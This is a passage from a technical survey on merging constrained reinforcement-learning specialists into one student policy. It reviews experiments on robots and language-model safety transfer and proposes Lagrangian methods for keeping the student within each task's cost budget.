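then no task-blind student can meet all the budgets, because meeting them all would make the left side no larger than the right. The converse holds too: if no student can meet all the budgets, some set of weights will show it. This follows from the linear structure of occupancy measures. In practice, a team could train a single task-blind agent to minimise the weighted cost. If even this agent stays above the weighted budgets, the team should suspect that the budgets are incompatible, though the agent may simply have trained badly.

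For example, suppose a robot can move slowly or quickly at each step of a 100-step episode. Each fast step among pedestrians adds 1 to the cost, as does each slow step on a busy road. Both tasks have a budget of 25, and each specialist has a cost of 0. If the student can't tell the two places apart, its expected costs add up to 100 while the budgets add up to 50, so it must exceed at least one budget. A larger network or more training data would not help.

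Letting the student see its own past costs would help. It could start slowly and speed up if the first step had a cost. Its costs would then be 0 among pedestrians and 1 on the road. But it could not learn this from the specialists' episodes, because the specialists never incur a cost and their data contain no example of what to do after one. If the student generated the episodes, the road specialist could label the state after a slow first step and teach the student to speed up.

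Experiments on recorded data show how much this confusion can matter. *Adaptable Safe Policy Learning from Multi-task Data with Constraint Prioritized Decision Transformer* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues) used 26 tasks from a public collection of recorded episodes. In 16 of them, a robot navigates around hazards. In the other ten, a robot runs under a speed limit. Each of five robots has two of these speed tasks, V0 and V1, with different limits. Each policy had to work with cost budgets of 10, 20, 40 and 80.

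The policies are Decision Transformers, networks that predict the next action from the recent sequence of states and actions and from two targets, the reward still to collect and the cost still allowed. They learn directly from the recorded episodes, without specialists. Xue and colleagues compared several versions:

- **CDT**, an existing method, uses a separate network for each task.
- **MTCDT** uses one network for all 26 tasks. Each environment has its own input and output layers, but the network has to infer the cost rule from the recent sequence.
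- **Prompt-CDT** also receives a short segment of an expert's episode on the task.
- **CoPDT**, their own method, receives a summary of a complete expert episode, in which one encoder handles the safe steps and another the unsafe ones. It also chooses a reward target that fits the remaining cost budget, because a network with incompatible targets tends to favour reward.

The following table shows the reported costs, averaged within each group of tasks. Costs are multiples of the budget, so a value above 1 is a violation.

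| Method | Navigation | Speed, V0 | Speed, V1 | Tasks within budget (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, separate networks | 2.9 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 7 |
| MTCDT, one network | 2.7 | 12.3 | 0.8 | 5 |
| Prompt-CDT, one network | 3.0 | 11.6 | 1.5 | 7 |
| CoPDT, separate networks | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 16 |
| CoPDT, one network | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 16 |

Sharing one network nearly doubled CDT's average cost, from 2.19 to 4.20 times the budget. The whole increase came from the V0 speed tasks, and the average cost on the other two groups fell slightly. For the two-legged walking robot, the cost on V0 rose from 1.9 to 24.5 times the budget and the reward more than quadrupled, while V1 stayed within budget with the same reward as before, as would be expected if the shared network ran at the V1 speed on both tasks. MTCDT could in principle have detected the error from its remaining cost allowance, which shrinks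 after each unsafe step, but it did not learn to use this information reliably.

The short expert segment hardly helped. Xue and colleagues explain that costs are rare, so a short segment may contain too few to identify the rule. CoPDT did much better, but its safety became very poor when they removed its task encoder.

CoPDT kept 16 tasks within budget with either separate networks or one shared network, but sharing changed which tasks those were. Five tasks came within budget and five others went over, so comparing only the total number of violations would not reveal the change. On the V0 task for the four-legged Ant robot, sharing raised the cost from 0.84 to 4.89 times the budget.

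These figures average over the four budgets, so a task that counts as within budget may still exceed the strictest one. CoPDT's shared network also earned much less reward than MTCDT's, with a normalised average of 0.38 against 0.57, and its reward was slightly negative on one button-pressing task. Separate CDT networks already exceeded the budget on 19 of the 26 tasks, so much of the violation had causes other than sharing.

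### Too little capacity

A student that has task information can still be too small to represent every specialist. Training then uses the available capacity to reduce the average loss, which may not improve accuracy where it is needed to stay within the constraint budgets.

Suppose a vehicle has to brake 5 metres before an obstacle when empty and 10 metres before it when heavily loaded, but the student can learn only one braking distance. The empty vehicle provides 90 per cent of the training data, and on either task one state in 20 lies between 5 and 10 metres from an obstacle.

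| Braking distance learned | Disagreement when empty | Disagreement when loaded | Average disagreement | Result when loaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 metres | 0 | 5% | 0.5% | Hits the obstacle |
| 10 metres | 5% | 0 | 4.5% | Stops in time |

A loss that counts disagreements prefers 5 metres by a factor of nine, although the loaded vehicle then hits every obstacle it approaches.

Xue and colleagues found that CoPDT was less safe with a smaller Transformer. Their test doesn't separate the effects of sharing and size, because a small network may also be less safe on a single task. A team could separate them by training one student per task and another of the same size on all tasks, then comparing their constraint violations on each task.

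### Shared policies that know their task

CDCP, the multi-task driving method of Guan and colleagues, gives the network a short text and a segment of an expert's driving that describe the current task. The network is a diffusion model trained on recorded episodes. It refines random noise step by step into a sequence of actions, guided by the desired reward and the remaining cost allowance.

The nine tasks combine three kinds of road with three traffic densities, and each has a cost budget of 25. Guan and colleagues compared CDCP with five existing methods they had adapted to the problem, most of which received a task number.

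| Method | Tasks within budget (of 9) | Mean cost | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTCPQ | 9 | 0.6 | −3 |
| CMTDD | 9 | 21.5 | 64 |
| CDCP | 8 | 23.1 | 270 |
| MTCDT | 6 | 22.2 | 108 |
| CMTDiff | 4 | 30.3 | 247 |
| MTCOptiDICE | 1 | 39.8 | 178 |

This MTCDT received a task number, unlike the one that Xue and colleagues tested. Its mean cost was below 25, but it exceeded the budget on all three easy-road tasks, with costs of 31 to 37. Giving a network the task number therefore doesn't guarantee that it will stay within every budget. The two methods that met all nine budgets earned far less reward than CDCP.

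CDCP's result of eight out of nine is less certain than it appears. Six of its nine costs lie between 24.4 and 25.2, with standard deviations of 5 to 8, and each comes from three training runs with ten test episodes per run. Guan and colleagues also selected the best model from each run. With so few episodes, a cost of 24.9 is hard to distinguish from one slightly over 25.

They also tested the parts of CDCP separately. Without the task descriptions, mean reward fell and mean cost rose slightly above 25. Removing a procedure that balances the tasks' gradients had the same effect, and also made cost and reward fluctuate more during training. This is direct evidence that interference between tasks can push a shared policy over its budget, although the effect was small and they reported only the mean over the nine tasks.

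### Changing the update

CDCP's balancing procedure adjusts each task's weight during training to keep gradients similar in size, but somewhat larger for tasks whose loss is falling slowly. Distillation could use this procedure with little change, because CDCP also learns by imitating recorded actions.

Balancing sizes does not stop gradients from pointing in opposite directions. Gu and colleagues address this by choosing the update that most helps the task that benefits least:

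maximise over d: min_i ξ_i ∇f_i · d − penalties

Here d is the change in the parameters, f_i is the expected return on objective i, and ξ_i is a preference weight. The penalties keep the new policy close to the old one and the update close to the ordinary average gradient. For distillation, f_i would be the negative of the imitation loss on task i. In the two-parameter example above, a step of the same length that changed only the second parameter would reduce both losses by about 1.4η, though the average loss would fall more slowly than with the ordinary update.

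Whenever a measured cost exceeds its limit by more than a small tolerance, their method ignores all the rewards in the next update and only reduces that cost. The guarantee for this rule applies to a policy drawn at random from those saved while the constraints were approximately met, so it may not hold for the last network, as with the mixture policies discussed earlier.

Gu and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that pursue several rewards under a cost limit, and compared it with LP3, an earlier method that adjusts weights on the constraints. A walking robot earned more than 800 for moving and more than 600 for keeping its height, compared with about 250 and 800 with LP3. A humanoid earned at least 400 and about 600 for moving in two directions, compared with about 400 and 300. The update is designed to raise the lower of the two rewards, and it did so in both cases. But each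 test had one robot in one environment, not several tasks with separate budgets. In most tests, the agent also began correcting violations only after 40 rounds of training.

*Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning* changes how an agent combines the gradients of several costs. At each update, the algorithm:

1. puts the constraints in random order and keeps the gradient of the first;
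2. goes through the rest and keeps a gradient only if it is neither nearly parallel nor strongly opposed to any gradient already kept;
3. picks one of the kept gradients at random and multiplies it by the share of constraints that it kept.

This might help a driving agent, for example. Staying in lane and avoiding other cars may require the same correction, so adding the two gradients makes the agent too cautious. Keeping above a minimum speed may require the opposite correction to staying in lane, so those gradients can cancel and leave the agent stuck. The paper reports better safety and higher reward than existing methods on tasks where simulated robots follow a circle or reach a goal with up to three kinds of cost.

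When two constraints conflict, the method keeps the gradient of whichever comes first and halves it. Over many updates, the result points on average in the same direction as the ordinary average gradient. The main difference is added randomness, which may help the agent escape a poor solution. The convergence bound contains a term that grows with the number of discarded gradients and doesn't shrink with longer training.

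Both methods could work with imitation losses, because they only need a separate gradient for each task. Those gradients would take a lot of computation for a very large student with many specialists, and they might not be worth the effort, since Gu and colleagues acknowledge that a simple weighted sum has performed competitively in other recent work. Random selection also seems a poor fit for tasks with strict budgets, because a single update could make the student more likely to exceed the budget on a task whose gradient the algorithm had discarded.

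Changing the update can help only if a better student exists. If two specialists require opposite actions in states that look identical, or if the network can represent only one braking distance, training will reach a point where every step that helps one task hurts another. The student then needs a task label or more capacity. Even when a better student exists, these methods would balance imitation losses rather than constraint costs. Gu and colleagues' rule for constraints responds to cost, but using it in distillation would require measuring the student's cost on each task throughout training.

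## What has been measured when specialists were merged?

A direct test would distil constrained specialists into one student and compare the student's expected cost on every task with the budget and with the specialist's own cost. A limited search of research preprints found no study that does this.

Some studies come close. CDCP and CoPDT report cost for each task, but their networks learned from recorded episodes rather than from specialists. Yang and colleagues distil a policy that has learned to explore safely, but use only one teacher and one target task. *Rethinking Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) treats language-model distillation as a CMDP, but the cost it limits is the student's divergence from its teacher. A student could stay within that limit and still cause harm if its few disagreements with the teacher occurred in dangerous states.

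Other researchers have merged real specialists and measured collisions or harmful answers, but without setting a budget for them. In one set of experiments the teacher had a budget, but the student learned from the teacher's whole history on each task rather than from a finished policy.

### Robots with a penalty for collisions

*COMPASS* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest comparison between specialists and the student that replaced them. It used four simulated robots: the wheeled Carter, the four-legged Spot, and the humanoids H1 and G1. Each robot had to reach a goal without hitting anything, using camera images, its own speed and the goal's position.

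All four specialists started from a navigation policy trained by imitation learning on data from Carter. Reinforcement learning then trained a correction for each robot to add to the original policy's speed and turning commands. The reward included points for getting closer to the goal, a large bonus for reaching it, and penalties for collisions and falls. The penalty for each collision was fixed, but training set no limit on the number of collisions, so the specialists' collision rates depended on the size of that penalty.

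Liu and colleagues then recorded 320 runs by each specialist, about 40,000 steps per robot, and saved the specialist's action distribution at every step. The student received a label identifying the robot and learned to match these distributions by minimising KL(specialist ‖ student). This is very close to the original policy distillation, with teacher-generated data, a task label and no cost term in the loss.

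Every policy was tested in 640 trials in each of four environments. A trial succeeded if the robot reached the goal in time without a collision. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the specialist's before the student's.

| Robot | Warehouse, one rack | Warehouse, several racks | Office | Combined scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carter | 91.5 / 90.6 | 91.8 / 91.9 | 72.0 / 73.4 | 85.4 / 85.3 |
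| H1 | 94.5 / 93.4 | 87.9 / 88.9 | 66.7 / 66.2 | 82.8 / 84.4 |
| Spot | 84.5 / 84.7 | 93.5 / 93.2 | 76.2 / 74.8 | 77.1 / 77.9 |
| G1 | 95.6 / 95.7 | 93.7 / 94.5 | 77.0 / 76.7 | 90.0 / 90.6 |

The student did better than the specialist in nine of the 16 comparisons and worse in seven, never by more than 1.4 percentage points. With 640 trials each, two success rates near 85 per cent can easily differ by 2 points by chance. The results therefore show no sign that merging did harm, though a loss of two or three points on one robot could have gone unnoticed.

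This is much better than the worst-case bounds for cloning suggest, but the conditions were favourable. The student knew which robot it was controlling and used the same image-processing network as the specialists, and the recorded runs started from random positions, which gave the data some variety. Liu and colleagues still warn that distillation can average behaviour across robots and affect some robots more than others.

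The success rate also counts collisions and timeouts alike as failures. Suppose a specialist collides in 5 per cent of trials and runs out of time in 10 per cent, while its student does the reverse. Both succeed 85 per cent of the time, but the student collides twice as often. If a trial with a collision has a cost of 1 and any other trial has a cost of 0, the collision rate is the expected cost. The experiment could therefore have tested a collision budget if Liu and colleagues had trained the specialists to a limit and reported collisions separately.

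In another test, they left all the failed runs out of the training data, expecting a better student. The results improved only marginally, and they suspect that the failed runs contain rare situations that are useful to learn from. Their explanation makes sense for a student that copies action probabilities. Leaving out a failed run removes the states just before a collision, where the student most needs examples, without changing what the specialist would do in any state.

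*Collision-Free Humanoid Traversal in Cluttered Indoor Scenes* (Xue, Liang and colleagues, 2026; not the CoPDT group) merged its specialists with DAgger, so the training data came from the student's own movements. The robot, also a G1, had to step over, crouch under or squeeze between objects. The specialists trained on 216 computer-generated obstacle courses and 139 scenes cut from a collection of furnished 3D rooms.

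The researchers then tested the student in 30 simulated rooms not used in training. It reached the goal without a collision in 95 per cent of attempts in the 15 easier rooms and 67 per cent in the 15 harder ones. A student trained only in the furnished rooms succeeded in 62 per cent and 1 per cent of attempts, respectively. Training in more varied and more difficult scenes helped, but there are no matching figures for the specialists, so it is impossible to tell how many of the remaining failures came from merging and how many came from the new rooms.

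A smaller experiment from the same study better isolates the student's effect. The researchers distilled the same specialists into three students that perceived obstacles in different ways, then ran each student 20 times on a real robot. The student with a map of occupied space succeeded 8 times, and the one with layered height maps succeeded 9 times. The third student, which received an arrow for each of 13 body parts pointing in a collision-free direction, succeeded 18 times. Twenty runs is a small sample, and part of the difference comes from how well each input copes with noisy sensors. But all three students were distilled from the same specialists, so checking the specialists alone could not have predicted which students would be safe.

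Imitating the specialists is not always enough to make a merged policy competent. In AutoMate, a 2024 project on robotic assembly, cloning and DAgger together fell well short, and the merged policy reached a success rate of about 80 per cent only after further reinforcement learning. AutoMate used task rewards, not cost budgets. If its specialists had been constrained, final training on reward alone could have raised the merged policy's cost, even if distillation had kept it within every budget.

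### Learning from a teacher with a budget

Algorithm distillation is another way to teach one network many tasks. It records an agent's learning history on each task, from first attempt to last, and trains a sequence model to predict each action from the history before it. On a new task, the model's parameters stay fixed, but its behaviour can improve between episodes as it accumulates a history of that task. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares its method with a safe version of algorithm distillation, trained on the learning histories of constrained algorithms such as the Lagrangian version of PPO.

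That version sometimes had a low cost because it achieved very little. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026), its return was below zero in every episode on HalfCheetah and Ant, two simulated running robots with a hidden speed limit. On HalfCheetah it never incurred any cost. A robot that hardly runs will stay within any speed limit, so a low cost means little unless the return is reported with it.

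Kwon and colleagues built a teacher that first explores to identify unknowns, such as the location of the goal or the speed limit, and takes more risks when more of its budget is left. It then switches to the best behaviour it has that fits the remaining budget. The student is a sequence model trained on the teacher's recorded actions. At each step it receives the history, the return it should still collect and the remaining budget.

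They compared recordings in which every episode started with the maximum budget to recordings in which the budget varied from one history to the next. In DarkRoom, a grid with a hidden goal and hidden obstacles, the fixed budget was 15 and the varying budget ranged from 1 to 15.

The fixed-budget recordings contain no episode that starts with a budget of 3 and no knowledge of the grid. The teacher's remaining budget reaches 3 only after it has incurred a cost of 12, and by then it has learned where some of the obstacles are. A student deployed with a budget of 3 therefore has no example of exploring carefully from the first step. Specialists trained to a single limit have the same gap, so a team that later tightens a budget can't expect the student to adapt just because the new budget is one of its inputs.

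Kwon and colleagues measured the gap by dividing all combinations of remaining return and remaining budget into 400 cells. In DarkRoom, the fixed-budget recordings covered 179 cells and the varying-budget recordings covered all 400. They then tested both students on new tasks, with budgets drawn from the whole range. The table gives averages over three training runs, with the fixed-budget student first. In CarGoal, a simulated car must find a goal among hazards it can sense only by touching them.

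| Environment | Return | Cost per episode | Episodes over budget (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 0.73 → 0.89 | 4.66 → 3.85 | 31 → 23 |
| CarGoal | 0.24 → 0.49 | 13.23 → 14.77 | 18 → 21 |
| HalfCheetah | 170 → 207 | 4.51 → 3.70 | 14 → 12 |
| Ant | 313 → 351 | 4.55 → 5.55 | 27 → 36 |

Varying the budget raised the average return in every environment, including PointGoal, a task similar to CarGoal but with a simpler robot. Cost fell in all three training runs in DarkRoom and HalfCheetah, but rose in all three in CarGoal and PointGoal. In Ant, the share of episodes over budget changed by +8, −14 and +30 percentage points in the three runs, so the average increase could easily be due to chance. Some of the benefit in DarkRoom may arise because the fixed-budget student trained only with the maximum budget and then had to work with smaller ones.

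Test budgets in DarkRoom averaged 8 and the better student's cost averaged 3.85, yet 23 per cent of its episodes went over budget. Those episodes are not necessarily violations. Finding violations would require the average cost on each task at each budget, but the reported costs pool all tasks and budgets.

The teacher went over budget in about 5 per cent of its DarkRoom episodes and 7 to 13 per cent of its Ant episodes, depending on which of its two versions was acting. The student went over budget in 23 per cent of its DarkRoom episodes and 36 per cent of its Ant episodes. In the other three environments, the student's share was between those of the two teacher versions or equal to the lower one. Kwon and colleagues didn't run the teacher on the test tasks, so these comparisons don't separate the effect of copying errors from that of the new tasks' difficulty.

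Their most surprising result for anyone choosing specialists is that a safer teacher could produce a less safe student. The stronger version of the teacher earned more and went over budget less often than the weaker one in every environment. Yet students that learned only from the stronger version did worse on cost than students that also learned from some of the weaker version's histories:

| Share of histories from the stronger teacher | Return | Cost per episode | Episodes over budget (%) |
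|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 75% | 304 | 2.23 | 11 |
| HalfCheetah, 100% | 463 | 8.41 | 30 |
| Ant, 75% | 296 | 2.72 | 15 |
| Ant, 100% | 419 | 6.15 | 48 |

The students with the higher return may have run closer to the speed limit, where a small copying error is enough to cross it. The weaker teacher's histories may also have contained more examples of slowing down after a mistake. Both explanations are guesses, since each setting had only three training runs, and the pattern did not appear in every environment.

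These experiments differ from merging specialists in other ways. Kwon and colleagues trained a separate student for each environment, and the tasks within an environment differ only in their layout or speed limit. The teacher follows hand-written rules for searching and for choosing goals or speeds, although a learned controller moves the robot in four of the environments. The student also has to work out an unfamiliar task for itself, while a student of several specialists would normally face only tasks that the specialists had learned.

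### Language models that refuse harmful requests

Some language-model developers now merge an expert in safe behaviour with experts in other skills. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 501-billion-parameter model. The company trained one expert for agentic work, such as software engineering and web search, and another for alignment, then merged them by on-policy distillation. The finished model refuses or redirects 88.9 per cent of harmful requests and complies with 81.5 per cent of harmless ones.

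These figures describe the finished model, so they don't measure the effect of merging. Measuring that would require running the same test on the alignment expert and the newly merged student. Reflection's safety training also includes reinforcement learning, which makes it harder to attribute the final scores to one step.

The 88.9 per cent is an average over conversation turns and types of harm. With ten equally weighted types, the model could reach this average by refusing 94 per cent of requests in nine types and 43 per cent in the tenth. The figure for harmless requests matters too, because a model that refused everything would score 100 per cent on the harmful ones.

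Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, measured safety more closely, but with one teacher at a time. Their main teacher was SafeLM, a small language model whose developers built safety into its pretraining by rewriting unsafe web pages as safe text, examples of refusal or educational articles. SafeLM keeps its safe behaviour well during later training but has poor general ability, so Shang and colleagues wanted to transfer that behaviour to a more capable student of the same size.

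In one version, the student continued passages from SafeLM's safety data, and SafeLM supplied its probabilities for each next token. In the other, SafeLM wrote the continuations and the student learned from them. Both students also trained on ordinary examples of helpful and safe answers, which contributed 30 per cent of the loss.

The researchers then sent each model harmful requests from four public test sets. They measured the attack success rate, the share of requests whose answers an automatic classifier judged harmful. Next, they trained each model on school mathematics problems, unrelated to safety, and repeated the test.

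| Model | Attack success before mathematics training (%) | Attack success afterwards (%) | General ability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM, with ordinary safety training added | 0.16 | 0.80 | 27.4 |
| Student that learned from its own text | 0.16 | 5.16 | 48.2 |
| Student that learned from SafeLM's text | 0.31 | 15.47 | 46.5 |
| Same starting model, ordinary safety training only | 2.58 | 14.16 | 48.0 |

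Before the mathematics training, the two students were almost equally safe. Neither gave any harmful answers on three of the four test sets, and on the fourth their rates of harmful answers were 0.6 and 1.3 per cent. After the training, the student that had learned from SafeLM's text had three times the attack success rate of the other. Testing only straight after distillation would have missed this difference. The same could happen with a constrained robot policy, so a team that trains a merged policy further should measure its constraint costs again.

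Shang and colleagues attribute the difference to the states in which the teacher gave feedback. They looked at places where the original model would have written a harmful word. When the model learned from its own text, the probability of such words fell almost as much as it had with SafeLM's pretraining. It fell far less when the model learned from SafeLM's text. This fits the theory behind DAgger, since a safe teacher rarely writes the beginning of a harmful answer.

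However, the comparison doesn't prove that the source of the text caused the whole difference. The student that learned from its own text also used the student-first KL divergence, the stricter order in the braking example, while the other student used the teacher-first order. A fairer test would change only the source of the text or only the KL order at a time.

The teacher also mattered. When the researchers replaced SafeLM with a teacher that had received only ordinary safety training, a student that learned from its own text went from 1.8 per cent before the mathematics training to 15.8 per cent after it. Even with SafeLM as the teacher, the student was no safer than a model with ordinary safety training once 20 per cent or more of the later training data was harmful.

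Shang and colleagues also transferred SafeLM's behaviour to two larger models from another family with a different tokenizer. After the mathematics training, the distilled 8-billion-parameter model had an average attack success rate of 11.9 per cent, compared with 16.7 per cent for the same model with ordinary safety training. But the distilled model did worse on one of the four test sets, at 18 per cent compared with 15 per cent.

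Refusal rates and attack success rates depend on which requests the testers choose, and Shang and colleagues set no limit that the teacher or the student had to meet, so these rates are not CMDP budgets. One could define a budget by giving each harmful answer a cost of 1, fixing the mix of requests and allowing an expected cost of, say, 0.01 per request. On these test sets, both small students would have met that budget before the mathematics training and exceeded it afterwards. But SafeLM was far below such a limit, so its students had more room for error than the students of a typical Lagrangian specialist.

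### What a conclusive study would report

To settle the question, a study would have to report the student's average cost on every task, with a confidence interval. The width of that interval depends heavily on the number of test episodes. Suppose episode costs have a standard deviation of 20, the budget is 25, and the student averages 24 over 100 episodes. The standard error is 20/√100 = 2, so the one-sided 95 per cent upper limit is 24 + 1.645 × 2 = 27.3, and the student may well be over budget. With the same average, it would take about 1,100 episodes to bring the upper limit down to 25.

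A study should name the worst task. It can claim that the student meets every budget if the upper confidence limit on each task's cost is below that task's budget. Showing that the student violates some budget takes more care, because noise can push a task's average over its budget. For example, if ten tasks each have a budget of 25, a true cost of 24 and a standard error of 2, there is a 97.5 per cent chance that at least one average will exceed the budget. To guard against this, researchers can rerun the worst task with new episodes or require its average to exceed the budget by 2.58 standard errors instead of 1.645.

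Researchers need to test the specialists under the same conditions as the student to tell whether the student's excess cost came from distillation or was already there in the specialist. In simulation, they can use the same random seeds for both, so that paired episodes have the same starting position and hazards. This also makes the added cost easier to measure. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 20 and the costs of paired episodes have a correlation of 0.8, the variance of their difference is 2 × 20² × (1 − 0.8) = 160, compared with 800 for unpaired episodes, so the study needs a fifth as many episodes. The correlation will be weaker if the student and the specialist soon take different paths.

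Random seeds also affect training. The Ant results changed direction between training runs, so a study should repeat the distillation several times and report each student separately. Testing one student for thousands of episodes gives a precise estimate for that student but doesn't show how another would perform.

The study should also report the share of episodes that go over budget and the size of the excess. Kwon and colleagues show why both are necessary. They tested A-Lag, a version of their student that adjusts its actions during deployment with a Lagrange multiplier. On Ant, 18 per cent of A-Lag's episodes went over budget, compared with 36 per cent of the plain student's. But A-Lag's over-budget episodes exceeded the budget by about 12 on average, compared with about 6 for the plain student, so the excess averaged over all episodes was about 2.2 for both.

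This sample from such a report uses invented numbers. Every budget is 25, and the ± values are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Task | Specialist's cost | Student's cost | Added cost | Costly episodes, specialist / student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 23.8 ± 0.6 | 24.2 ± 0.6 | 0.4 ± 0.3 | 41% / 42% |
| B | 23.9 ± 0.7 | 27.9 ± 0.9 | 4.0 ± 0.7 | 42% / 51% |
| C | 24.3 ± 0.6 | 25.2 ± 0.7 | 0.9 ± 0.4 | 43% / 45% |
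| D | 26.4 ± 0.6 | 26.3 ± 0.6 | −0.1 ± 0.3 | 48% / 48% |

The student is within budget on task A and over budget on tasks B and D. The specialist for B stayed within budget, so distillation caused that violation. On D, the student copied a specialist that was already over budget, so the team should retrain that specialist first. Task C needs more test episodes because the interval for the student's cost includes the budget. The average cost over the four tasks, 25.9, would indicate a problem but not which of these repairs to make.

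## Does a Lagrangian penalty in student training remove the violations?

Ordinary distillation leaves cost out of the student's loss. Constrained distillation puts it back by looking for the student closest to the specialists among those that meet every budget:

minimise Σ_i D_i(π_S) subject to J_i(π_S) ≤ d_i for i = 1, …, n

Here D_i(π_S) is KL(π_S ‖ π_i), summed over the states that the student visits on task i. The task rewards don't appear, because the student gets its skill from the specialists. With a Lagrange multiplier λ_i for each task, the student minimises

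Σ_i [ D_i(π_S) + λ_i (J_i(π_S) − d_i) ]

Many constrained specialists are trained with a Lagrangian penalty, and student training can use the same method with imitation in place of reward. The most similar methods that have been tested each use a single teacher, so the case for using it with several constrained specialists rests on theory and indirect evidence.

### One multiplier per task

A primal-dual algorithm solves the problem by alternating between the student and the multipliers:

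1. Run the student for a batch of episodes on each task, recording states, actions and costs.
2. Average the cost per episode on task i to get an estimate Ĵ_i.
3. Ask specialist i for its action probabilities in the states that the student reached on task i.
4. Update the student with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. On task i, the reward for each step is log[π_i(a|s) / π_S(a|s)] − λ_i C_i(s,a).
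5. Change each multiplier to max(0, λ_i + η(Ĵ_i − d_i)), where η is the step size.
6. Repeat, then test the final student on every task with new episodes.

Because step 4 treats the log-ratio as a reward, the update accounts for later states as well as the current one. This should avoid the cycling that Czarnecki and colleagues found when they mixed reward with an update that ignored later states.

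Suppose a student has costs of 30 and 18 on two tasks, both budgets are 25, both multipliers start at 0 and the step size is 0.05. The first multiplier rises to 0.05 × 5 = 0.25. The second would fall to −0.35, but multipliers can't be negative, so it stays at 0. If the next batch gives costs of 27 and 19, the first multiplier rises to 0.35 and the second stays at 0. A single multiplier for the average cost would have stayed at 0 throughout, because the averages, 24 and 23, are both below 25.

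The tasks' costs should be on similar scales. If another task has a budget of 0.01 and a cost of 0.02, its multiplier rises by only 0.0005 per round and takes 2,000 rounds to reach 1. Dividing each task's costs by its budget lets the same step size work for all the tasks.

### What the penalty can repair

If every specialist is within budget and the student copies them all exactly, the student is also within budget and the penalty is unnecessary. The penalty matters when the student cannot copy the specialists exactly, when it has not yet learned to, or when a specialist is over budget.

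The vehicle that could learn only one braking distance is a case of the first kind. Braking at 5 metres gave an average disagreement of 0.5 per cent but made the loaded vehicle hit every obstacle, while braking at 10 metres gave 4.5 per cent and no collisions. If a loaded trip passes one obstacle and a collision has a cost of 1, any multiplier above 0.04 makes 10 metres the better choice. Training might still not find it, because if braking at 6 metres causes as many collisions as braking at 5, a small change in the student does not reduce the cost.

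A single decision shows how the penalty corrects a specialist that takes too many risks. If the risky action costs 1 and the safe one costs 0, the best student is

π_S(a) ∝ π_i(a) exp(−λ_i C(a))

Suppose the specialist takes the risk half the time and the budget is 0.25. The multiplier that meets the budget exactly is log 3, about 1.10. At 1.0 the student's cost is 0.27, and at 1.2 it is 0.23. Small errors in the multiplier therefore change the cost only slightly here, whereas a 2 per cent change almost tripled the cost of the low-temperature targets discussed earlier. The KL term keeps the student's probabilities near the specialist's, so they change smoothly with the multiplier. Added rewards for randomness play a similar role in the last-iterate proofs.

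No multiplier can remove the violations if the student cannot meet all the budgets at once. In the fork example, a task-blind student's two costs always add up to 10, while the budgets add up to 8. With a step size of 0.05, the sum of the two multipliers rises by at least 0.1 every round. The penalties eventually outweigh the imitation loss, and the student may lose its skill at other tasks that share the network. Multipliers that keep rising while costs stay the same are a sign that the student needs a task label, more capacity or looser budgets.

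### A constrained version of Distral

The same idea extends to Distral, where each task policy π_i trains alongside a shared policy π_0. The derivation below starts from the objective of Teh and colleagues, who did not test the resulting method.

1. Give each task policy the constraint J_i(π_i) ≤ d_i, and subtract λ_i(J_i(π_i) − d_i) from Distral's objective.
2. Hold π_0 and the multipliers fixed. The terms λ_i d_i are then constants, so task i is an ordinary Distral problem with the reward R_i − λ_i C_i.
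3. Distral's formula for the best task policy applies, with the advantage for this combined reward.
4. Split that advantage into a reward part A_R and a cost part A_C, both calculated on the assumption that π_i acts afterwards.

The result is

π_i(a|s) ∝ π_0(a|s)^α exp( β [ A_R(s,a) − λ_i A_C(s,a) ] )

where A_R also counts Distral's later penalties for leaving the shared policy and its bonuses for randomness. After each update of the task policies, λ_i rises or falls with the measured cost on task i, as in the algorithm above.

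The shared policy affects how large λ_i has to be. In a one-decision example, the risky action brings 1 more unit of reward and 1 more unit of cost than the safe one. The budget is 0.25, α is 0.5 and β is 1. The table gives the multiplier at which the task policy meets the budget exactly, and the cost if the multiplier instead stays at 2.10.

| Shared policy's probability of the risky action | Multiplier needed | Cost if the multiplier stays at 2.10 |
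|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 2.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 3.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 4.40 | 0.77 |

If other tasks reward the risky action, their policies make it more likely under π_0, and π_0 then pulls task i's policy towards it. Task i goes over budget until its multiplier rises enough to cancel that pull, even though its own reward and cost haven't changed. Teh and colleagues mention that each task could have its own c_KL, the strength of the pull, though this adds more settings to tune. A lower c_KL for a task with a strict budget would reduce how far its multiplier has to rise.

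These constraints apply to the task policies but not to π_0, which averages those policies and can still exceed the strictest budget. To deploy π_0, a team would have to run it on every task and give it a multiplier for each budget. Because π_0 does not take the task as an input, there might be no version of it that meets every budget.

### Should an unsafe student move closer to its teacher?

Two tested methods give opposite answers, and the difference lies in how far each one trusts the teacher.

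Yang and colleagues call their method SaGui, short for "safe guide". Their guide learns in a simulator or laboratory, where accidents do no lasting harm. It sees the hazards but not the goal, and it earns reward for covering distance while staying within a cost budget. The student then has to reach a goal in a new environment with the same hazards. Its reward is

R(s,a) + λ log π_guide(a|s)

and the student's update also subtracts λ times the expected future cost. The same multiplier therefore sets both the penalty on cost and the pull towards the guide. When the student is over budget, both grow. When it is safely below budget, both shrink and it can concentrate on reaching the goal.

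The SaGui experiments used three Safety Gym environments with 1,000-step episodes and budgets of 5, 8 and 25, with ten training runs in each environment. SaGui was the only method in the comparison whose final student was both safe and successful in all three. A Lagrangian agent without a guide learned to stay within budget in the two simpler environments but not in the hardest, where all the objects changed position every episode. A safe guide can evidently make Lagrangian training easier, but none of the tests kept the guide and removed the cost penalty, so they don't measure how much the penalty adds to plain distillation.

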